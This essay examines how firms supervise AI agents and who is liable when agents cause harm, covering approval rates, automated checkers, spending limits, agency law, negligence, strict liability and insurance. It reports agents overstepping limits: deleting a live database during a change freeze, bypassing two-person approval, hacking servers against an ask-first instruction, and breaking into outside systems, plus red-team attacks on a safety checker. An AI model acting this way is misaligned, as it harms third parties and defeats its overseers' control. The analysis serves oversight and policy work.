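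The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the checker, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%.

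Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) argues that people most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. That seems plausible, but users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

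A more basic objection is that a firm that can't tell whether its agent is reliable must now trust an automated checker whose reliability it can't judge either. With auto mode, the same company makes both the agent and the checker. Anthropic concedes that for somebody who already reviews every action carefully, using it means "trading your own judgment for a classifier", and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

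The objection has less force for routine actions. A checker has a narrower job than an agent, and testers can measure its performance by giving it actions they know to be harmful. Even an imperfect checker can do better than a tired person who catches one dangerous command in seven. But the small firm can't run such tests itself, so it depends on figures from the company selling the checker. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the checks.

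### Limiting the damage

A firm can also accept that some harmful actions will get through and limit the damage they do. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), Malhotra, an engineer at Anthropic, describes an agent that was deleting computing jobs that appeared unneeded. A fault removed the condition that specified which jobs to delete, so the agent's request matched every job. It deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting around 20 engineers. The agent was using Malhotra's access, so every deletion had a valid permission.

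Nobody could have reviewed 200 deletions in 90 seconds. Malhotra estimates that a limit on deletions would have stopped the agent after a few dozen. Afterwards, a neighbouring team set a limit that resets every hour, so agents can still do routine cleanup. Only people can override the limit, though agents can ask them to.

Such limits depend on reliable identification. An agent that could choose its own name could get a new allowance by changing that name, so in Malhotra's design the surrounding software attaches it. Identifying agents can therefore help prevent harm as well as trace it.

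Malhotra would let an agent act without human approval if it can restore the previous state and the possible damage from a mistake is acceptable. The agent would then leave a record of the action. Otherwise, a person must approve it.

It also matters whether anyone would notice the mistake. If the supplies agent forgets to order toner, the printer runs out and somebody complains, but if it pays £20 too much for every box, the overpayments could continue for years. The firm could return an overpriced box only if somebody noticed before the return period ended. A receipt sent straight from the wholesaler to the office manager would help, because it wouldn't depend on the agent's account of the purchase. It would also help if the wholesaler held each order for two hours before dispatch, so that the firm could cancel it without paying for a return.

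Tomašev and colleagues recommend matching the amount of monitoring to how important a task is, how easily somebody can verify the result, and whether anyone can reverse it. For the small firm, that might look like this:

| Task | How easily a mistake shows | Whether the firm can undo it | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Easily, by repeating a few searches | It has nothing to undo | Check a sample |
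| Reorder the usual toner | When the box arrives | Yes, within the return period | A monthly spending cap and a receipt |
| Lease a new printer | Perhaps not for months | Only by paying a penalty | Approval of the plan and of the final contract |
| Pay a supplier at a new bank account | When the real supplier asks for its money | Rarely | A second person who phones the supplier first |

Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task that can't be verified as a whole into parts that can each be verified. They would also set lower spending caps for agents without an established record, grant sensitive permissions only for the duration of a task, and automatically cut off an agent when its behaviour looks abnormal. They warn that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy jobs, so a hundred correct toner orders would be a poor reason to let the supplies agent negotiate a lease.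 They don't test whether their framework reduces losses.

Evidence from failures supports their emphasis on how people set agents up. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents and found that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, as well as on the model. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and its user found out afterwards. That same year, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. Requiring a second approval helps only if the agent can't bypass it. Because the study includes only reported incidents, it can't show how common such failures are.

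### Rules that require approval of every action

Anthropic opposes such rules because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules about whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

A law requiring approval of every action could do less good than expected, as the firm's twenty agents show. Suppose reviewers recognised only 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study. If the firm kept one reviewer, its agents would slow to 30 actions an hour, and about one harmful action a week would get through instead of 24. Almost all of that improvement would come from the slowdown, since a cap of 30 actions an hour with no reviewer would let through only 1.2 a week. If the firm hired twenty reviewers to keep its agents at full speed, about 21 of the 24 harmful actions would still get through.

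An approval rule does have advantages. An inspector can easily check whether somebody approved an action, and a firm that found the rule too expensive might leave dangerous work to people instead of agents. Anthropic's preferred standard is much vaguer. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have claimed to meet that standard because it had monitoring tools and staff who could stop the tests.

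A narrower rule would avoid much of the problem by requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse. The firm's reviewer could then keep up, since perhaps five of the agents' actions an hour would be irreversible. Where possible, the rule should list these actions by type, such as any payment to a new account, so that it doesn't depend on an AI model to detect the risk. A regulator could also require firms to test their supervision by planting harmful actions and counting how many get through, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This would measure whether people can intervene effectively, which is what Anthropic says matters.

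Anthropic also claims it is too early to require any particular form of supervision. This claim is less convincing than its case against approving every action, since Anthropic already recommends human review for the riskiest changes.

### Evidence that control existed

A know-your-agent record that contains only a name and a mandate can't show whether anybody could have stopped the agent. To show that, it would need further entries. The example uses the £480 order for cartridges that didn't fit the printer, with invented details:

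| Entry | What it should contain | The cartridge order |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | What the agent could not do, and what enforced this | £500 an order, enforced by the card company |
| Workload | How many actions the agent took and how many the reviewer had time to examine | 20 orders that month, with time to check 40 |
| Check | Who or what checked the action, when, and with what information | The office manager, before dispatch, with a product code but no printer model |
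| Tests | How many planted mistakes the check caught, how many good actions it blocked, and who ran the test | Two of ten wrong orders caught and no good ones blocked, in a test by an outside auditor |
| Stopping | Who could stop the agent, and how long it took when they last tried | The office manager, in four minutes |
| Undoing | The deadline for reversing the action, and how often reversals succeed | 14 days, with nine of the last ten returns accepted |

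In this example, the office manager had the time and power to stop the order, but she lacked the information to see that it was wrong. An approval log would not show this, because it would record only that she clicked "yes".

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. These could supply some of the evidence, but they wouldn't be enough, since control also depends on the firm's own arrangements. For example, two firms could use the same certified agent, but only one might have a reviewer with time to check its orders.

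The record would also have to show what was true when the agent acted. A provider can change the model, and a firm can raise a spending limit, so each entry needs a date and a version. The firm would have a reason to alter the entries in its favor after something went wrong, so someone outside the firm should hold a copy. Most of the record could stay sealed until a dispute, because a wholesaler doesn't need to know how busy the office manager is before it sells her toner.

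## Liability of a principal who could not control the agent

The firm may have to pay for the cartridges even though the office manager couldn't tell from what she saw that they wouldn't fit the printer. A principal can be liable on several legal grounds, and only some of them depend on whether the principal could have prevented what the agent did. The details vary between countries.

| Route | What the injured party must show | Whether lack of control protects the principal |
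|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The principal permitted the act | Only if the act fell outside the permission |
| Apparent authority | The principal gave outsiders good reason to think it had permitted the act | Rarely |
| Instrument | The principal used the software, and the software did the act | Rarely |
| Negligence | The principal failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Often |
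| Strict liability | An activity or product that the rule covers caused the harm | No |

### Orders the firm never wanted

A human agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal's words or conduct reasonably led the agent to believe was allowed. Apparent authority protects outsiders, and exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Suppose a firm tells a wholesaler that a purchasing clerk places its orders, but doesn't mention that the clerk's limit is £500. If the clerk orders £700 of toner, the firm will probably have to pay for it.

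These rules fit software awkwardly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement's definition of agency requires the agent to agree to the arrangement, which software can't do.

According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This leaves the principal worse off than if the agent were an employee. An employer can sometimes avoid liability when a worker does something unrelated to the job, which lawyers call a frolic, but a firm can't make that argument about its own tool.

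American statutes on electronic contracts take a similar approach. Proskauer, another law firm, notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and a federal law called E-SIGN has similar provisions. As Baker McKenzie (2026) explains, E-SIGN's definition of an "electronic agent" includes a program that acts without anyone reviewing its actions at the time. A contract isn't invalid merely because such a program helped to make it, but E-SIGN requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. If a thief copied the supplies agent's key and ordered £400 of toner, the wholesaler would still have to show that the order was legally attributable to the firm.

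A mandate that sellers can read would limit apparent authority. If the agent's credential includes the £500 limit, the wholesaler can't reasonably believe that the firm authorised a £700 order. The firm would have no such defence against the £480 order for cartridges that don't fit, because it authorised purchases of that kind and size.

The firm might argue instead that the order was a mistake. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how difficult this can be. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine tried to reverse the trades, but to justify this it had to show that the other side knew about the mistake. The majority of the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held the trades binding. The minority would have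 asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the result as a gross error.

It is unclear whether the majority's test applies to AI agents, which make choices that their programmers never considered. Under the minority's test, the firm could probably get out of an order for 4,000 boxes of toner, but not the cartridge order, which looks normal.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

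In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that the chatbot told him to book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused his claim. Desai and Riedl quote the airline's defence that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives".

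A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in 2024, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal understood Air Canada to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a final decision, but it concerned less than C$1,000 and doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it didn't decide that a company is liable for its software however careful it has been. Air Canada also ran the website and could have corrected the chatbot's answer, whereas the small firm can't correct the way its agent reads a supplier's page.

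In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that software Workday sells to employers for screening applicants had discriminated against him. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday can be liable as the employers' "agent". The court was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so it assumed his allegations were true and didn't decide whether any discrimination had happened.

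The agent in *Mobley* is Workday itself, under employment discrimination law. The ruling doesn't make software a legal agent or release the employers from liability. It matters to the small firm mainly because a provider may sometimes be liable alongside the customer. But a court would need some other legal basis to apply that idea to a toner purchase.

### The midnight booking

Control matters most when liability is based on negligence. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May 2026, examines negligence through a hypothetical case. The paper summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

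In the example, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She keeps her contact and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, so the agent can't get her details. It hacks into Z's servers, which keeps them offline for longer, and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first, but didn't because she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

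Z and its customers would face obstacles at each stage of a negligence claim:

- **Duty of care:** Company Y has no relationship with Z's other customers. If it owes them a duty, it may owe one to the whole world.
- **Breach:** Alice gave a sensible instruction and repeated it every time. She could have stayed up to watch the agent, but then she might as well have booked the class herself. IMDA suggests judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user".
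- **Causation:** The hack could have resulted from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's wording or some combination. The agent's reasoning suggests that better wording wouldn't have helped, but such text isn't always a faithful account of why a model acted.
- **Remoteness:** A defendant pays only for foreseeable types of harm, although it need not have foreseen exactly how they would come about.

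The group disagreed about remoteness. A company that uses a trading agent should foresee that the agent might lose other people's money, even if nobody could have predicted that it would do so by stealing. A cyberattack is a much less foreseeable result of using an agent to book a class. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so people who use them should foresee that they might cause unexpected harm. But this reasoning does not identify any particular type of harm, so it could make people liable for almost anything.

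IMDA accepts that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care. If so, Z's customers could not claim against anyone in negligence, even though a know-your-agent record would identify Alice.

The paper came out two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident makes it harder for a company that builds general-purpose agents to call hacking unforeseeable, but it has less effect on whether Alice can. A similar argument applies to supervision. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that agents often do too much, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail. A principal could cite this to show that it did all it reasonably could, but a claimant could reply that giving such an agent the job was careless.

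Desai and Riedl would put more effort into preventing these disputes. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look to software to prevent them. Much of their argument concerns APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests to another. Another scholar worries that an agent might order a thousand pizzas, but a pizzeria's system could refuse any order above twenty. This works well when the agent uses the intended interface, but Alice's agent bypassed it.

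### Strict liability

A strict liability rule would let Z's customers recover without proving that anybody was careless. In the best-known English example, *Rylands v Fletcher*, water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay regardless of fault. Some members of the Singapore group thought this was a useful analogy for cases where an agent does something unexpected, but others were reluctant to class AI agents with dangerous things.

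IMDA describes a version in which several companies, such as the model's developer, the provider and the deployer, are liable to the victim. One might pay first and then recover part of the money from the others. Legislators could also confine the rule to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, cap the amount, or exclude victims too many steps removed from the agent.

Strict liability still gives a company a reason to test its agent if testing prevents accidents, because the company then pays damages less often. The Business Times argues that the incentive would disappear, since a company that tested thoroughly would have the same exposure as one that didn't. That is true of the damages for a single accident, but not necessarily of the total a company pays. Whether the saving from fewer accidents justifies the cost of testing depends on how often victims trace the harm to the company and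 how well the testing works.

### When liability makes a principal careful

Suppose a firm's agent sometimes causes an outsider a loss of $100,000. Precautions would cost $600 a month and reduce the monthly chance of this from 2% to 1%. They are clearly worthwhile for everyone together, since they prevent an average of $1,000 of harm a month. Under strict liability, though, the firm saves only the part of that $1,000 it would otherwise have had to pay. If r is the share of cases that victims trace to the firm, p₀ the chance without precautions, p₁ the chance with them and H the harm, then

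monthly saving = r × (p₀ − p₁) × H

| Cases traced | Chance with precautions | The firm saves | Worth $600 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | $500 | No |
| 95% | 1% | $950 | Yes |
| 95% | 1.8% | $190 | No |

The first two rows support know-your-agent frameworks, because a firm that cares only about money will take the precautions once victims trace more than 60% of cases. In the last row, the firm has so little control over the agent that the same precautions lower the chance of harm only to 1.8%. Even with perfect tracing, they would save the firm just $200. Tracing then gets victims compensated but doesn't make the firm more careful, nor should it, because spending $600 to prevent $200 of harm is wasteful.

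Strict liability can still affect whether the firm uses the agent. Without precautions, the agent causes an average of $2,000 of harm a month, so with 95% of cases traced, the firm should expect to pay $1,900. If the agent earns the firm only $1,500 a month, the firm will do better without it. Dropping the agent is also better overall, because it causes more harm than it earns. A firm whose agent earns $2,500 a month would keep it and pay for the damage.

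Under a negligence rule, a court that compared costs and benefits wouldn't blame the firm for omitting precautions that cost more than the harm they would prevent. The firm would pay nothing and keep the $1,500 agent, while the victims would bear the loss. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence rules encourage people to take care but do little to limit how much they engage in a risky activity.

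Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when precautions work well. If only half of cases are traced and precautions halve the risk, a careless firm expects to pay $1,000 a month in damages and a careful one pays nothing, so spending $600 on precautions is worthwhile. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell which firms were careful. IMDA's group expected proof to be slow and expensive, and some members thought it might be impossible to discover what had gone wrong inside a model. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where a principal has little control and outsiders have little chance of proving fault.

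### The moral crumple zone

Making a principal pay for harm it couldn't prevent may also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

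The office manager is at some risk of this. If she approved the cartridge order, the provider could easily blame her for the mistake, even if her approval meant little.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the agent and controlled that choice. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper which argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Some of IMDA's group made the related argument that the people who build and use agents choose how much freedom to give them, knowing that agents are unpredictable.

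California has already adopted part of this position. According to PYMNTS, the state's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars people and companies that build, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the system. A claimant still needs a legal basis for the claim, so the law does not make every user liable.

The reply is convincing for a business that understood the risk and kept the savings. It is much weaker for the office manager, who may have had no say in whether the firm bought the agent, and it is also weak for someone like Alice if the provider advertised the agent as safe for everyday use. It also justifies compensation better than blame, because a firm that chose to run a risk can owe a stranger $100,000 even if nobody there behaved badly.

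This suggests putting strict liability on organisations and reserving personal penalties for people who had real control. The entries described earlier, on what a reviewer could see and how long she had, would help a court decide whether she had such control.

### Terms that make the customer responsible

Providers' contracts tend to shift losses to the principal. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts. According to a survey of provider terms by Loyal Agents, OpenAI's agreement for business customers, in force since January 2026, states that OpenAI and the customer are independent contractors and not each other's agents.

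Some terms go further and take away the customer's right to sue. OpenAI published terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub on 10 November and revised them on 18 November, hours after the news site Digiday asked about them. In Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, lawyers said the original wording could have restricted claims unrelated to the service, including claims over material businesses had published before signing up. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this. The revised release covers claims arising from a business's own "Business Agent", a chatbot that represents the business. One lawyer thought customers could still sue for damages.

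Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) describes an Anthropic policy, effective from 12 November, that requires human oversight of high-impact decisions affecting people's rights and wellbeing. The requirement is sensible, but a customer whose staff can't keep up with its agents would be in breach of contract as well as exposed to claims.

These terms bind only the people who agreed to them. If the small firm accepts that it is solely responsible, it will have trouble recovering its £480 from the provider. A stranger whose data the agent leaked did not agree to them and can still try to sue the provider. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that courts may also look closely at a company's attempts to disclaim responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act also limits some disclaimers.

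IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the end user bore the whole risk. In the deterrence example, that would be the worst outcome, because the user might cut the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.8%, while a provider able to cut it to 1% would have less reason to do so. A contract could offer better terms, such as letting a company cancel anything its agent bought in the past week, which would suit a firm that reviews purchases every Friday. But small customers can rarely negotiate such terms. The law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed several agent platforms' contracts and found that most contained only standard disclaimers and few dealt with risks specific to agents.

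### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make both operators and developers liable when AI agents hack computers. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity. As Dickinson Wright points out, laws of this kind generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not know that its agent is hacking.

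MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would apply parts of the existing law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

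The liability of a principal with little control depends heavily on whether the recklessness must be the principal's or the agent's. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article Hawley published shortly before the announcement, in which he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". By that standard, an American Alice would probably not be liable, because she told her agent to ask first. But MeriTalk's summary of the bill uses "recklessly" to describe what the agent does. Alice knew she was running an agent, so a court might hold her liable if it found the hack reckless, though it isn't obvious what recklessness would mean for software.

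The bill deals only with hacking, so it wouldn't help anyone whose agent bought the wrong cartridges. It had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. The bill is separate from the similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat also released draft legislation on 7 October to make it easier to sue AI developers.

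Some claimants are relying on existing law. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents' conduct and the safety of its products. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and has also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

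### Principals who answer late or cannot pay

OpenAI is easy to find and has plenty of money, but the victims of its agents have still had to wait for answers. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared code for programmers, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. More than five months after the attack, Dickinson Wright reported that OpenAI had said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and OpenAI says it has now notified "dozens of third parties".

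Delay in notifying victims can make the harm worse. The agents in the RubyGems attack tried to collect API keys, which work like passwords between programs. An owner who hears about a theft the same day can cancel the key before anyone uses it. Compensation months later doesn't restore that chance, so it would be useful for any rule about naming principals to include a duty to notify victims within a fixed time.

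Other principals will answer promptly and have nothing to pay with. Suppose the firm in the deterrence example can halve the risk for $600 a month but has only $20,000. It can't lose more than that, so at 95% traced the precautions save it

0.95 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $190

The precautions saved the firm with almost no control the same amount. Both firms will skip them, but here that is a loss, because the precautions would prevent an average of $1,000 of harm a month. An accident victim would recover at most $20,000 of the $100,000.

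Compulsory insurance could solve both problems. An insurer that covered the full $100,000 would need to charge about $1,900 a month for a careless firm and $950 for a careful one, ignoring its own costs and profit. The $950 discount would persuade the firm to spend $600 on precautions. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm takes them. If it charges every firm the same, firms have no financial reason to be careful, and insurance may make matters worse. Insurers would therefore want evidence that supervision works, such as the results of tests with planted mistakes.

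A company could also take on the risk as part of the sale. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that agent providers may look for third parties willing to act as the customer's legal agent. Payment companies already do something similar when they become the "merchant of record", the official seller in a transaction, and accept some of the liability.

IMDA leaves insurance to future work, and the hardest part may be that many AI agents can fail at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 customers like the careless firm would collect $1.9 million a month in premiums and pay out about the same. But if a flaw in one popular model caused accidents at 300 of those firms in the same month, and victims traced 95% of them, the insurer would owe $28.5 million, or fifteen months of premiums. Car insurers face less of this risk because drivers don't usually all make the same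 mistake at once. An insurer could limit how many customers it covers on any one model, but it would need to know which model each agent runs on and when the provider changes it.

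## Telling AI agents apart and holding the AI system itself accountable

Insurance and strict liability help a victim only if there is somebody to insure or sue. If the small firm closes and nobody switches off its supplies agent, the agent could keep ordering toner from a prepaid account, using a credential that identifies a company that no longer exists. In other cases, the responsible party may be in a country whose courts won't cooperate, have no money or, as Shambaugh found at first, be impossible to identify. After an event like the Hugging Face attack, it may not even be clear how many agents there are to trace.

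A law could require every agent to have a human owner or guardian, but in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that this would be enough. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Other owners may hide behind anonymous shell companies, and those who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. The researchers expect ownerless agents to become common, but they offer no figures to support this.

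Even an ownerless agent needs a computer, and whoever runs that computer can often switch it off. That would prevent further harm but wouldn't compensate for harm already done. Leibo and colleagues look to maritime law, which faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were distant or hidden. A court can arrest the ship itself and, if the owners don't appear, sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. A court might likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. But a ship is a single object in one place, and it is much less clear what a court would seize if it arrested an agent.

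### What counts as one agent

Suppose the small firm is still in business and makes a copy of its supplies agent. The firm tells the original to buy toner as cheaply as possible and the copy to get toner delivered by Friday. The copy reserves the same toner with three wholesalers, keeps the order with the earliest delivery and cancels the other two. The two wholesalers whose orders were cancelled each lose $90 in handling costs and want to ban the agent responsible.

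| What "one agent" could mean | Number of agents here | What a ban would do |
|---|---|---|
| A model | One, which every other customer of the model also uses | Shut out thousands of firms that did nothing wrong |
| A running copy | Two | Hit only the copy that cancelled, which may have finished its job and stopped running |
| An account | One, if both use the firm's account | Hit both, including the one that cancelled nothing |
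| A group that shares memory | Two, until they start sharing notes | Depend on when the wholesaler counted |

Each of these answers is useful for some purpose, but none reliably identifies the thing whose behaviour a penalty would change. A wholesaler that wants its $90 needs to know which account placed the order, because the account leads to the firm. A provider correcting a tendency to over-order needs to know which model was used, since every copy probably has the same fault. Someone trying to stop a purchase under way needs to know which running copy is making it.

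*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that identifying the AI to hold accountable means finding out which AI systems share goals. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if the twins are equally happy whichever of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything Betty does and give Betty her savings before a court can take them, so the law has to treat the twins as one to deter them.

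The firm's two copies could resemble either pair of twins. If each pursues only its own instruction, fining the original won't affect how the copy behaves. If both share the goal of keeping the firm supplied with toner, a fine on either one matters to both. Arbel and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. They think it would be hard to say whether the two would cooperate or compete.

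Outsiders can't easily settle such questions by watching how agents behave. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. An agent's boundaries can also change. It can create helpers for a few minutes, mix models from several companies, or have its model, instructions and memory replaced one at a time until none of the original parts remain.

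### Why finding the human may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to the humans behind them, which is what know-your-agent frameworks aim to do. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a unit with stable, coherent goals, so that a court could penalise it.

They argue that the law will need thick identity even when the human principal is solvent and easy to find. They compare this to the case of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart should sometimes be liable, for instance if it ignored warning signs, but it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company can't read its employees' minds or watch all of them constantly, whereas the employee can prevent the murders by not committing them.

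Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent's principal is in much the same position as Wal-Mart, because nobody fully chooses an agent's goals. A trainer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples in ways the trainer may not expect. They compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, only to find that it thinks the bedroom is allowed. Further training rewards the model for persisting until it solves a problem. The provider and the user then add their own instructions, so even a careful user may be unable to predict what the agent will do.

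This is a good account of why liability may not make a principal any safer, as with the firm whose precautions cut the risk of an accident only from 2% to 1.8%. It doesn't show that penalising the agent would work better. If Kolt is right that the usual penalties don't deter software, then when a principal has too little control over an agent, the sensible response is to restrict the agent or stop using it.

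### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal vehicle called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be a legal person, as ordinary companies are, so it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own it and have to disclose that they did, but AI agents would run it. For the supplies agent, it might work like this:

1. The firm registers an A-corp, declares itself the owner and puts in $2,000.
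2. It gives the A-corp's master key to an AI agent that acts as manager.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents. One may spend up to $500 on toner, while another may only read catalogues.
4. A wholesaler checks each token against a public registry and makes its contract with the A-corp.
5. If an order causes harm, the wholesaler sues the A-corp and collects from its assets.

The wholesaler wouldn't need to know how many copies were involved. Anything done with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't avoid liability by blaming a sub-agent. The firm could normally lose only what it had put into the A-corp. But courts could hold the firm liable for more if it had given the A-corp too little money, mixed their finances or used the A-corp to hide fraud, and the firm would remain liable for any wrongdoing it had ordered.

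This gives the wholesaler a defendant, but thick identity also requires the A-corp to have consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues would leave that to the agents rather than have regulators try to discover the goals. They expect agents to sort themselves into A-corps with consistent goals, because an agent can do nothing without resources, above all computing power, and the A-corps would hold them.

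A manager has an incentive to share broad powers only with agents it is confident share its goals, because it could lose everything, with no legal remedy, if it gave the master key to an agent with different goals. It would give other agents narrow, temporary tokens. The Istanbul agent, for example, might let the Copenhagen agent research taxis to the airport before trusting it with anything else. If a manager misjudged this, agents with conflicting goals would race to spend the A-corp's money until it could no longer pay for the computing power they need. Selection would therefore favor A-corps whose agents shared the same goals.

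Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, and require businesses to check for them. Voluntary use would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with it. Some agents would lie about their credentials, some customers would prefer secrecy, and some businesses would prefer not to check.

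### Whether AI agents respond to incentives

The case for penalising AI agents through A-corps depends on four premises:

1. Humans can't prevent some of the harm AI agents do, even when they know they will have to pay for it.
2. AI agents respond to incentives, including legal ones.
3. A penalty deters only if it falls on the unit whose goals led to the harm.
4. Money and competition will turn each A-corp into such a unit.

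The second premise could mean several things, some much better supported than others. Agents clearly adapt to obstacles. If a tool fails they try another, and if a computer is slow they may move the job elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues treat legal penalties as another such obstacle, and offer an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and watch language models change their choices. But a model that reads about a fine in its instructions may be taking it as a hint about what the user wants. It is harder to show that an agent will hold back mid-job because a court might take money months later.

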